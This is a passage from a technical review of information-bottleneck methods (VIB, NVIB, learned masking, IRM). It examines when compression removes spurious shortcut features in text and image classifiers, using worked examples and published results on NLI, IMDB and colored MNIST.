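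Masking gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in all 21 combinations of classifier and task. For BERT, the gains ranged from 0.01 percentage points on one sentiment dataset to 1.3 on separating subjective from objective sentences. On the IMDB movie reviews, its accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.0%. Another form of learned noise, λ-mixing, did not bring the same gains. When Chen and Ji trained the same classifiers with it, BERT stayed within about half a point of its accuracy under ordinary training, and the convolutional network lost nearly five points on one sentiment task.

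The masks also appeared to change which words influenced predictions. Chen and Ji used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to rank words across the IMDB reviews. The top three were "live", "butcher" and "thrilling" for ordinary BERT, and "powerful", "thrilling" and "outstanding" for the masked version. "Butcher" looks like an accidental cue. But Chen and Ji didn't test the classifiers under a distribution shift, so we don't know whether the change in influential words made the masked version more reliable.

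Another problem is that the penalty does not limit how much the classifier learns about the text. Chen and Ji applied it to the mask alone, with a prior that keeps every word with probability 0.5. A word that the mask always drops therefore receives a penalty of one bit, the same as a word that it always keeps, and when the penalty is zero, every word still gets through half the time. At test time, the model multiplies each embedding by its keep probability. In a recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, the most frequent words all had probabilities near 0.5, so their embeddings were roughly halved but still identified the words. The method ranks words by importance more than it removes them. Because the ranking depends on how useful a word is in the training data, a word such as "not" should rank high in NLI.

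### Regulating how many vectors attention can read

Even if every token vector were pure noise, the number of vectors would still reveal the sentence's length, which can be a shortcut. *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (Henderson and Fehr, 2022) presents a bottleneck, NVIB, that also controls how many vectors a Transformer's decoder can read.

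For each token, their encoder outputs a mean, a variance and a non-negative **pseudo-count** that sets how much weight the token's vector receives. The prior adds one more component with a pseudo-count of 1. If three tokens have pseudo-counts of 4, 0 and 5, the total including the prior is 10, so the tokens get weights of 40%, 0% and 50%, and the prior gets 10%. Attention combines these weights with the usual match between query and vector. A token whose weight is zero contributes nothing to attention, and if all the pseudo-counts are zero, only the prior contributes. The KL penalty has one part for the Gaussians and one for the weights, so training can make vectors noisier, remove them or do both. Formally, the encoder outputs a Dirichlet process, a distribution over mixtures with no fixed limit on the number of components.

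Henderson and Fehr tested this on a small Transformer that encodes a sentence and then reconstructs it. The encoder and decoder had one layer each, and the sentences were 5 to 20 tokens long. They compared NVIB with a simpler model that kept vectors at fixed intervals and added light Gaussian noise to them. The table gives reconstruction quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with the original on a scale of 0 to 100.

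| Method | Share of vectors kept | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIB | 79% | 99.5 |
| NVIB | 47% | 92.3 |
| NVIB | 36% | 55.4 |
| NVIB | 17% | 31.9 |
| Fixed intervals | 50% | 99.5 |
| Fixed intervals | 25% | 95.3 |
| Fixed intervals | 10% | 70.4 |

On average, models that learned which vectors to drop did worse than models that dropped them by position. The comparison is not quite fair to NVIB, because the settings that kept fewer vectors also penalized the content of the remaining ones much more heavily. Results also varied a lot between runs, and some NVIB models reconstructed sentences almost perfectly with about half the vectors. The experiment shows that NVIB can regulate the number of vectors, but Henderson and Fehr left its usefulness for specific tasks to later work.

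*Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2023) trained a deeper version with a six-layer encoder, and limited the decoder to two layers so that it could not learn the task alone. Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to every attention layer of a pretrained Transformer without further training. They first chose settings under which the new attention function matches the old one, apart from a negligible variance. They then raised the variance and the weight of the prior by hand, relative to statistics from the fine-tuning data, so the noise is tuned rather than learned. They report that this improved text summarization on out-of-domain data. A new domain changes many features of a text at once, so the improvement can't be traced to any particular shortcut.

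### Noise as a diagnostic tool

Other designs keep the model's weights fixed and use learned noise to find which parts of an input the model needs. Schulz and colleagues insert the mixing formula into a trained image classifier and fit λ to one image at a time. They start at λ ≈ 0.993, which lets through about 7 bits per dimension, and take ten optimization steps. The loss rewards a confident prediction of the target class and penalizes information. Each location's score is the amount of information that remains there, in bits.

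In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to BERT fine-tuned on several classification tasks. They inserted the noise after the ninth of BERT's twelve layers and scored each token by the total information that remained. To check the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens from the input and ran the model without the bottleneck. On IMDB, the probability of the target class fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 when they chose the tokens by integrated gradients, a widely used alternative, and 0.011 when they chose at random. On MNLI, a large NLI dataset, it fell by 0.374, compared with 0.244 for LIME, the best alternative. Integrated gradients did slightly better on the AG News topic dataset.

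In one MNLI example labeled "contradiction", the word "never" received most of the emphasis from layer 7 onward. Someone auditing a classifier for the negation shortcut would look for this pattern. But the score does not show whether BERT treated "never" as a cue on its own or used it to compare the two sentences, since both uses require the word.

A low score also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that a region with zero bits is unnecessary for the prediction, but they warn that the network may still use it when no noise is added. If a sentence contains a core feature and a spurious one, either of which is enough for the prediction, the fitted noise might block the spurious one and give it a score of zero. The original model could still rely on it in other sentences.

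### Noise that is not learned

Many models already train with the same amount of noise on every token. Standard dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and word-embedding dropout does this to whole words, at the same rate for the entire vocabulary. At a rate of 20%, a classifier would still receive "not" in 80% of its occurrences, so the shortcut would remain worth learning. Chen and Ji point out that word dropout is meant to stop a model from relying on any single word, whereas their masks have a separate learned rate for each word. All their classifiers, including the baselines, also used 20% dropout, so the gains from masking were in addition to any from dropout.

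*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on the Alpaca dataset, the score on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of responses, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. On three newer datasets, the gains were 8 to 10%. So noise can help a great deal even when the model doesn't learn where to add it. But AlpacaEval measures response quality, not reliance on particular cues, and this kind of noise doesn't push the model to drop one cue rather than another. Without a penalty, a network that trains its own embeddings can also offset the noise by making the vectors longer. In a VIB, the ½μ² in the KL term penalizes this.

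Noise can be selective without being learned. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, object that uniform dropping treats all tokens as equally informative. Their method replaces some tokens with the average embedding of the vocabulary, but only tokens that are easy for the base model to predict from context, such as the most predictable half. The dropout rate rises during training. When they trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters repeatedly on small specialized datasets, the method outperformed dropout, weight decay and NEFTune on mathematics and programming tests. The selection rule has little bearing on shortcuts, because a word can be easy or hard to predict from its context whether or not its relation to the label is spurious.

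### How information gets around the noise

In the earlier hypothesis, "The shop was not open at three", a bottleneck after layer 9 could replace the vector at "not" with pure noise and still leave information about the negation at other positions. Attention let every position read from every other in each of the nine layers before the bottleneck, so the vector at "open" and the vector that the classifier uses for its prediction may both have picked up the negation as early as the first layer.

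Henderson and Fehr's fixed-interval model discarded every second vector after the encoder, yet the decoder still reconstructed unseen sentences almost perfectly. The missing words must have reached the decoder mostly through neighboring vectors, although the encoder had only one attention layer in which to copy them. Training strongly favored this copying because the same positions were missing throughout, so the result doesn't show that Transformers usually copy this much.

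The measurements in pretrained models suggest less mixing. Li and Eisner estimated that a token's code carried about 50 nats of information, of which about 3.5 came from the surrounding sentence. Jiang and colleagues' deletion test implies that positions in BERT's ninth layer still largely represent their own words, since deleting the top-scoring words had a large effect. But 3.5 nats is about 5 bits, which is enough for a shortcut, since one bit can record that there is a negation nearby.

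Residual connections give information another route around the noise. If the noise affects only the attention output, or only the vectors that attention reads, the residual stream still carries a clean copy of the token, so the noise has to act on the stream itself. Henderson and Fehr's bottleneck avoids this problem because it sits between the encoder and the decoder, and the decoder has no other access to the input sentence.

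A late bottleneck can still limit the total amount of information that reaches the classifier. If it covers every position, everything the classifier learns about the input must pass through it, and the copy of the negation at "open" also adds to the penalty. But a noisy position does not mean that the word at that position has no influence. For example, *OTCR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts information from scanned forms with a Gaussian bottleneck on each token, placed after a complete pretrained encoder has mixed text and layout. Removing the bottleneck lowered scores by 0.61 points for recognizing entities and 0.48 for relations. This is evidence that the bottleneck works as a mild regularizer, but by that stage a token's noise level is a poor guide to which words or visual details the model has used.

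To guarantee that a token has no influence, the noise must enter at its embedding, before the first attention layer, with no clean copy bypassing it. Later layers then receive the token only through its noisy vector, and by the data processing inequality they cannot recover more about it than that vector contains. Jiang and colleagues describe tokens as still distinct after BERT's first layer, but by then one round of attention has already mixed information between them. The noise must also stay on when the model is in use. Chen and Ji apply their masks in the right place, but at test time the masks only scale the embeddings. Finally, one token's noise level must not depend on the other tokens, since a network that sets it after reading the whole sentence could signal the negation by making "open" noisier.

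Training takes more computation when noise is added at the embeddings. Every pretrained layer then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so fine-tuning has to adjust those layers and send gradients through all of them. Li and Eisner needed only 100 seconds per pass through 10,000 sentences on a single graphics processor, partly because ELMo stayed fixed beneath their bottleneck.

The greater drawback is that the network must set how much of a word to keep before it has any context. In the shop example, the presence of "not" is the spurious feature, but its meaning is part of the core feature. Without "not", the hypothesis becomes "The shop was open at three", which contradicts the premise that the shop closed at noon. A model that compared the meanings perfectly would then answer "contradiction", the same wrong answer that the shortcut gives. A later bottleneck could in principle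 keep the result of the comparison and discard the fact that a negation occurred, but only because attention has already mixed the tokens. That mixing also makes it impossible to remove a single word there.

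## When compression removes a spurious feature and when it keeps it

A bottleneck reliably removes a shortcut only if the core feature already contains all the information the shortcut carries about the label. To see why, suppose the label Y takes two values with equal probability, and the input contains a core bit C and a spurious bit S, which agrees with Y in 90% of the training examples.

If C always equals Y, a code that keeps only C carries 1 bit about the label and 1 bit about the input. Adding S raises the input information to 1.47 bits without improving the prediction. Keeping S instead of C gives only 0.53 bits about the label. The code with only C scores highest for every β between 0 and 1, so even a tiny penalty removes S.

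The result changes if C agrees with Y only 80% of the time and errs independently of S. This is the earlier negation example with the two percentages swapped. Suppose also that after a distribution shift, S agrees with Y only 10% of the time, while C is as reliable as before.

| The code keeps | Bits about the label | Bits about the input | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
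| C only | 0.28 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| S only | 0.53 | 1.00 | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 0.64 | 1.83 | 90% | 10% |

Above the same threshold as before, β ≈ 0.13, the best code now keeps S and drops C.

Accuracy also falls to 10% without compression, because a classifier that receives both bits follows S, the stronger evidence in training, whenever the two disagree. But it gives its answer a probability of only 69% in those cases, while a classifier that receives only S gives every answer 90%. Compression therefore removes a sign that the answer might be wrong.

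### Fully and partially informative core features

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) built a theory around this difference. They call core features **fully informative** if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once we know them, and **partially informative** otherwise.

A fully informative feature need not predict the label perfectly. If 20% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the input, C agrees with Y only 80% of the time, but S still adds no information about Y once C is known. By the data processing inequality, S then can't be more informative about Y than C is. So when a shortcut is more informative about the training labels than the core feature, as in the table, that is a sign that the core feature is only partially informative.

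Ahuja and colleagues think that core features are fully informative in most datasets with human labels, because people label an image by the object in it, not the background. They make an exception for blurred objects, where a person may use the background instead. NLI data could contain both kinds of example. If the meaning of the two sentences determines the label, a negation word adds no information about it. But if the pair is ambiguous and someone wrote the hypothesis to fit an assigned label, the negation word may reveal that label.

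Their simplest example has a core bit C that equals the label and a spurious bit S that agrees with it more than half the time. A linear classifier weights the two bits and predicts 1 if

w_C·C + w_S·S ≥ ½(w_C + w_S).

Every choice with w_C > |w_S| classifies all four combinations of the bits correctly, so empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training to lower the average loss, can't distinguish these classifiers by their training error. But only those with w_S = 0 remain correct for every value of S outside its training range. With w_C = 1 and w_S = 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.95, and an input with C = 0 and S = 3 scores 2.7, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

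Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant for such shifts. It uses data from several training environments, such as NLI datasets from different sources, to find a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. It doesn't help in this example, because every classifier with w_C > |w_S| makes zero errors in every environment, however strongly S correlates with the label there. IRM therefore can't exclude any of these classifiers, even with infinitely many environments.

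Compression narrows the choice of representation. Among the representations that allow zero error, the one with the lowest entropy keeps only the core bit, C. That bit has an entropy of 1 bit, while the core and spurious bits together have 1.47 bits if they agree 90% of the time. The spurious bit alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but relying on it causes errors.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classification. They assume the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus independent noise. Any weight on a spurious feature then adds some of that noise to the classifier's output, which raises the output's entropy without reducing errors.

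Their method is not a VIB, though. It minimizes entropy only among classifiers whose average error stays below a threshold, whereas a VIB can trade accuracy for compression. It also penalizes the entropy of the classifier's output (or the variance, in the practical version) instead of the rate of a noisy code. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of compression but doesn't provide a guarantee for the VIB loss.

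### Shortcuts that only IRM can exclude

Compression alone fails to remove a spurious feature when the core features are only partially informative. Ahuja and colleagues show this with an example that has two core bits and one spurious bit. The label is 1 if exactly one core bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, but noise flips it with probability q. The spurious bit copies this noisy label with an error rate below q, so it predicts the label better than the core bits do.

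If q = 20% and the copy has an error rate of 10%, the two core bits together carry 0.28 bits about the label and 2 bits about the input, while the spurious bit carries 0.53 bits about the label and 1 bit about the input. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck would exclude the core features. A flexible encoder could combine the two core bits into one, but the bottleneck would still favor the spurious bit because it predicts the training labels better.

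IRM can exclude this shortcut if the shortcut's reliability varies between the training environments. Suppose the spurious bit matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 85% in another. The label's odds given that bit then differ between the two, so no single estimate is right in both, whereas the odds given the core bits are the same in every environment.

A dataset may contain one spurious feature that is a noisy copy of the core feature and another that is a noisy copy of the label. The bottleneck excludes the copy of the core feature and IRM excludes the copy of the label, so Ahuja and colleagues combine the two methods. The table gives their results on which methods have a guarantee. In the table, overlap means that every value a feature takes after the shift also occurred in the training data.

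| Task | Core features | Core features overlap | Spurious features overlap | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck with ERM | Bottleneck with IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Fully or partially informative | No | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
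| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression | Fully informative | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partially informative | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding a bottleneck to ordinary training makes a difference in only one row, classification where the core features are fully informative and the spurious features take new values. Since we seldom know whether the core features are fully informative, Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the bottleneck with IRM, which has a guarantee in every case where any of the four methods has one.

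The combination can require data from many training environments. In the theorem for regression with partially informative features, the number of environments must exceed twice the number of input dimensions. For a 768-dimensional sentence vector from BERT, that means more than 1,536 separate sources of data. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle* also starts from IRM and adds an objective related to a deterministic form of the bottleneck. The paper claims to prove that this objective filters out spurious features under suitable assumptions, and its approach extends to non-linear classifiers.

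### Why the training data must cover the core features

The first row of the table is an impossibility result. If a gap separates the two classes in the training data, more than one boundary fits through it. Two such boundaries agree on every training example but disagree elsewhere, so the data can't show which is right. If later inputs fall where they disagree, any deterministic method will fail in one of the two cases. Compression can remove spurious features, but it can't supply missing information about how the core features behave.

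Regression avoids this problem because each label gives the approximate value of a linear function, and enough values determine the function everywhere. A class label shows only which side of the boundary an example is on.

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that full overlap is a stronger condition than necessary. The core features may take new values after the shift as long as every boundary on them that is optimal in training remains optimal. New examples that lie far from the gap, on the correct side of every such boundary, meet this condition.

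The row where both kinds of feature overlap is more surprising, because ordinary training has a guarantee there without any bottleneck. In a revised version of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues tightened the condition to require overlap in the combinations of core and spurious values, not just in each separately. This matters because C and S in the two-bit example could always agree in training. Each would then have taken both values, 0 and 1, but no training example would show what to predict when they differ.

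Negation words in NLI don't obviously violate even the stricter condition, because large training sets contain hypotheses with and without negation under every label. If the meaning of the sentences is fully informative, the theory doesn't predict that a classifier with the lowest possible error will fail when the correlation changes. Yet classifiers do rely on negation. The theorems describe ideal solutions with unlimited data, so the cause may be limited data, the course of training, or core features that are only partially informative.

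One of the theorems does cover the course of training. In the example with the weights w_C and w_S, ordinary gradient descent eventually brings the ratio of w_S to w_C to zero, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues compared it with gradient descent plus a variance penalty, with S and C agreeing 90% of the time in training. When the ratio had fallen to 0.001 with the penalty, it was still at least 0.09 without it. Their lower bound for ordinary training shrinks only with the logarithm of training time, so reaching 0.001 that way would take impractically long. Compression can therefore be useful even where ordinary training would eventually find the same solution, though the proof covers only this small example.

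### Counterexamples with fully informative core features

Deng and Jia also constructed two cases in which combining the bottleneck with IRM selects the shortcut. In both, the label is the sign of a core number (ignoring label noise).

In the first case, the core number is −3 or −1 in one training environment and 1 or 3 in the other. The spurious number is always −2 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so its sign matches the label. Because it never varies within an environment, its entropy there is zero. After the shift, the spurious number is always 1 while the core number is −1 or 3, so a classifier that uses the spurious number is wrong half the time.

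In the second case, the core number takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, so its entropy is 2.58 bits. The spurious number takes one value for each label, and its entropy is 1 bit. Either number alone predicts the label perfectly in training, so minimizing entropy selects the spurious one, and every prediction is wrong when its relation to the label reverses.

These failures fall outside the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, which requires the spurious features to be noisy functions of the core features. In these cases, the core number is a noisy function of the spurious one, or the spurious number depends directly on the label. They show that the theorem's guarantee can fail when its assumption doesn't hold. Deng and Jia attribute the failures to spurious features that separate the classes perfectly in all the training environments and carry less information than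 the core features.

Compression favors the shortcut partly because the linear encoder can't merge the six values of the core number into two. A non-linear encoder could keep only the sign, so both numbers would take the same amount of information to encode. Compression would then favor neither the shortcut nor the core feature. Kolchinsky and colleagues found the same tie for labels that the input determines exactly. Deng and Jia break the tie by adding counterfactual supervision, which specifies what the label would be if part of the input were different. They prove that their method recovers the core features in linear classification, even with data from a single environment.

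### Many shallow cues against a few deep features

Researchers who apply VIBs to text often rely on a different argument, based on the number of features. In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) reason that a model can solve the real task without superficial shortcuts, so the shortcuts are redundant once the model has the deep semantic features. They hypothesize that a model needs many more shortcuts than deep features to reach the same accuracy, and that a bottleneck should therefore keep the few deep features rather than the shortcuts, because the deep features form a more concise code. They report better transfer to most of the other NLI datasets they tried.

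For example, suppose a deep feature matches a binary label 97% of the time, and seven shallow cues each match it 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the seven cues is also right about 97% of the time.

| The code keeps | Accuracy | Bits about the label | Bits about the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deep feature | 97% | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Seven cues, each separately | 97% | 0.86 | 5.9 |
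| The majority vote of seven cues | 97% | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| The majority vote of nine cues | 98% | 0.86 | 1.0 |

The first two rows support the hypothesis, since the deep feature scores higher than seven separate cues at any β above about 0.01. The other two rows show the weakness, which is that the penalty applies to what the code contains and not to how many features the encoder reads to compute it. If the encoder combines the cues before the bottleneck, seven cues incur no more penalty than one, and with nine cues the shortcut is the better code at every β. The VIB of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues sits on top of BERT's sentence vector, so all of BERT can combine the cues before the bottleneck.

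A bottleneck on the word embeddings would come closer to penalizing each cue, but it would also penalize every word that the deep feature depends on. Comparing the meanings of two sentences requires most of their words, whereas a shortcut such as negation requires only one, so a penalty at that level may well favor the shortcut.

A shortcut is redundant if the model has learned a sufficiently good core feature, but the core feature likewise adds little if the model has learned enough shortcuts to predict nearly all the training labels.

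*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, published in June 2026, starts from that opposite situation. In it, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, consider language models trained by reinforcement learning on whether their final answers are correct. The core feature is the reasoning a problem requires, and the shortcut might be a variable name or the length of a sentence. They assume that in the training data the reasoning tells nothing more about the reward once we know the shortcut:

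R ⊥ C | S,

where R is the reward. This is the condition for fully informative core features with C and S exchanged. Under it, a code that keeps the shortcut loses nothing by dropping the reasoning, and any positive β makes dropping it worthwhile.

The theorem depends on the assumption. Chen and colleagues show that training "admits" a solution based on the shortcut and argue that it is biased toward that solution. If the training data contain exceptions that the reasoning explains and the shortcut doesn't, C adds information beyond the shortcut and the exact result no longer applies. Negation in NLI has many such exceptions. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow set of mathematics problems in which the same surface pattern always accompanies the same answer.

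As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose rewarding the individual steps of a solution, using a process reward model. A shortcut that yields the final answer doesn't supply valid intermediate steps, so it no longer earns the full reward. This changes what the bottleneck's code must predict instead of how much information it may contain. The process reward model can also have shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues require that these differ from the shortcuts of the model it scores.

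### Cost in bits and difficulty of learning

Shortcuts are often called simple, which can mean either that they take up few bits in the code or that they are easy to learn to compute. A VIB penalizes only the number of bits. Recording whether two sentences contradict each other takes at most 1 bit, and so does recording whether a negation word is present, although the contradiction is far harder to detect.

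Chen and colleagues define a feature's complexity by how hard it is to learn, measured as the smallest number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. They also write down the bottleneck objective, but they describe it as a "conceptual surrogate" for training, and the decisive step of their proof uses the number of samples. Their argument is therefore about the bias of ordinary training toward easy features. It doesn't show that shortcuts take up fewer bits or predict what an explicit VIB penalty would do.

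The cost of learning has its own theory of compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare models by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the training labels with its help:

total = L(p) + N × (average bits per label that the model p leaves to be specified).

L(p) is the length of the model's description, and N is the number of training examples. L(p) is estimated from the excess loss a network accumulates while it learns, so a model counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

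Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while the core feature takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.2 (these numbers are again invented). The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 6,000 examples, and the core feature does beyond that. A third model might also recognize which source each example came from and use that source's habits. If it takes 50,000 bits and leaves 0.15 per label, it gives the shortest total above 960,000 examples, so more data can first make a model more robust and later make it less robust.

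Marty and colleagues tested these predictions with small image networks on colored digits. Across their settings, the dataset sizes at which the networks changed their main feature had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory, which assumes each model uses a separate set of features, predicts a sudden switch.

Both terms of the VIB loss are averages over examples, so β has the same weight at a thousand examples as at a million, whereas a model's description length matters less as data accumulate. Increasing β also doesn't make the core feature easier to learn. Pretraining might, as Marty and colleagues suggest, because a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure that a core feature requires.

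Marty and colleagues' result is compatible with another theorem of Chen and colleagues, in which more data from the same distribution don't help. That theorem applies to a model that already predicts from the shortcut alone. After a distribution shift, the model's error is at least (1 − η)δ regardless of the number of training examples, where η is the share of problems on which the training shortcut still holds and δ is the minimum average loss on the rest. Marty and colleagues allow the core feature to be the better predictor in training, so extra examples bring more exceptions to the shortcut, eventually enough to justify the added complexity of the harder feature.

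Experiments also show that a network's reliance on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as on how predictive the feature is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that vision models can depend on non-core features more than the features' predictive value warrants. Changing how easily a network could extract a feature from natural images could change which features the models relied on. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easy spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature even with unlimited data, and that networks keep the spurious feature in their representations after they have learned the core feature well.

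A VIB seems better suited to this leftover information than to the slow start. Once a network has learned a fully informative core feature, the spurious one adds bits to the code without adding information about the label, so the penalty encourages the network to drop it. Before that, the spurious feature may be the only useful information in the code. In the two-bit example with C equal to Y, a network that hasn't yet learned to compute C would lose 0.53 bits of information about the label by dropping S, and a moderate penalty wouldn't outweigh that loss.

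### Generalization bounds and distribution shift

Generalization bounds, such as those of Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) and Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), also give theoretical support for the bottleneck. These bounds concern the gap between performance on a training sample and performance on new data from the same distribution. Like a test set from the training source, they don't reveal reliance on a spurious feature. In the two-bit example, a classifier that uses only S satisfies such a bound with a gap close to zero, but its accuracy falls to 10% after the shift.

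*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) examines how a shift affects prediction. If a code keeps all the information about the label and the classifier makes the best use of it, the model reproduces the training data's probability of each label given the input. If those probabilities are wrong after a shift, the model's predicted probabilities are wrong too. To do better, the code must discard information that helped prediction in training. In the example with partially informative C, this means discarding S, which lowers training accuracy from 90% to 80%.

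Discarding information is therefore necessary, but the paper shows that it isn't sufficient. The bottleneck uses no information about environments and "blindly discards data-features", so it can increase the concept shift, which is the change in how the label depends on the code. In the two-bit example, we can measure this shift by the average KL divergence between the label's distribution given the code after the shift and the same distribution in training. The divergence is 1.81 bits when the code contains both bits. It rises to 2.54 bits if compression removes C, which the training data favor, and falls to zero if compression removes S.

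## Tests under controlled shift in image models

Researchers can color a digit red or green without changing its shape, whereas deleting "not" from a sentence also changes its meaning. With images, they can therefore set how often a spurious feature matches the label in training, change that frequency afterward, and measure how much the predictions depend on the feature.

### Measuring reliance on a feature

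Ahuja and colleagues used a dataset of colored MNIST digits from earlier work on invariant risk minimization (IRM). The task is to predict whether a digit is below 5. The dataset's designers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly would still be only 75% accurate. They then colored each digit red or green. The color matches the noisy label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set.

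| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the reversal | Accuracy in the worst group | Answers that change with the color |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Uses color only | 85% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy after the reversal measures the practical harm of relying on color, but it depends on the shift the experimenter chose. The color-only classifier would score 50% if the colors were random instead of reversed. A classifier that ignores the image also beats the color-only classifier after the reversal, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model has learned the core feature.

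**Worst-group accuracy** is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and feature where it does worst, such as low digits in red. It doesn't depend on how common each combination is in the test set. But someone has to record the feature for every test image, and the measure can't reveal reliance on a feature that nobody recorded. A group can also score badly because its images are hard to classify or very few.

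The last column comes from recoloring each digit and comparing the classifier's answers before and after. This test isolates color best because nothing else in the image changes. However, it doesn't measure accuracy, so the classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score. Counting changed answers also misses cases where color changes the predicted probability without moving it across 50%. In photographs, the edit may leave traces that affect the prediction.

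### Linear problems and colored digits

Ahuja and colleagues reported accuracy under a shift for ERM and IRM, each with and without a bottleneck. They also trained an oracle on data in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. Some of their tests were small synthetic problems for linear models. In one, a few numbers represent an animal (a cow or a camel) and others represent the background (grass or sand). The background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three training environments. The background numbers are about 100 times as large as the animal numbers, so a linear model can use them much more easily. In another problem, the spurious feature takes a different pair of values in each environment.

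The table converts their error rates on the linear problems to accuracy.

| Test | Core features | Training environments | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cows and camels, linear | Fully informative | 3 | 58% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Cows and camels, linear | Fully informative | 6 | 63% | 98% | 54% | 57% | 100% |
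| Changing cue, linear | Partially informative | 3 | 52% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 99% |
| Changing cue, linear | Partially informative | 6 | 67% | 74% | 86% | 81% | 99% |
| Ten digits in ten colors | Fully informative | 2 | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 99.0% |
| Low and high digits in two colors | Partially informative | 2 | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 70.4% |

The cow and camel results agree with the theory for ordinary training, in which the bottleneck removes the background when the animal determines the label. The combination with IRM has the theoretical guarantee that covers the most cases, but it failed with six environments. On the changing cue, the scores with six environments have standard deviations of 18 to 20 percentage points, so they don't establish a ranking. A linear regression problem with partially informative core features gave small differences in the expected direction.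 With three environments, the squared error was 13.4 for ERM, 13.0 with the bottleneck, 11.2 for IRM and 10.4 for the oracle.

In the ten-digit task, each digit has its own color. The color always matches the digit in one training environment and at least 90% of the time in the other, but the test colors are random. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned the bottleneck on images like the training set, which gave them no information about the shift, it raised accuracy by 11.5 points. The gain was 10.4 points when they tuned it on images like the test set. They describe the bottleneck with ordinary training as close to the oracle on problems with fully informative core features, but on this task it closed only 30% of the gap to the oracle.

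In theory, compression should fail on the two-color task. Shape carries 0.19 bits about the noisy label, color carries 0.39 bits, and encoding either takes 1 bit. For an ideal bottleneck, color therefore scores higher than shape at every β, and an empty code scores higher than both when β is above 0.39. On reversed colors, guessing from an empty code is more accurate than following the color. The bottleneck's 50.2% accuracy is what guessing would give with two classes, so the rise from 16.8% is not evidence that the network learned to read digits.

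The tuning matters even more. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights for this task using 2,500 images with the reversed colors, and they call such tuning a limitation of all current approaches to this dataset. When they tuned on images like the training set instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%, so obtaining the 67% required examples of the shift.

### The penalty in these experiments

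In all these experiments, Ahuja and colleagues used their variance penalty rather than a VIB. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so limiting the variance of a layer's activations also limits their entropy. On both digit datasets, they found the penalty much more effective when applied to the layer before the output than to the output itself.

The variance term resembles one part of the VIB loss. If a VIB's means average zero in each dimension, the ½μ² term in its KL penalty averages half their variance. But the variance term is used without the VIB's noise, so a network can lower the penalty and keep all its information. Dividing every activation by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 but leaves every prediction unchanged. In a VIB, the smaller means would be harder to distinguish from the noise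 unless the network also shrank σ, which would add about 2.3 nats per dimension to the KL penalty. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages the rescaling, but Ahuja and colleagues trained the ten-digit network without it.

Their gains therefore show that a penalty inspired by the bottleneck can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but not how much a Gaussian encoder with a KL penalty would reduce it on the same images. The failures aren't direct evidence against a VIB either.

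### Photographs and later benchmarks

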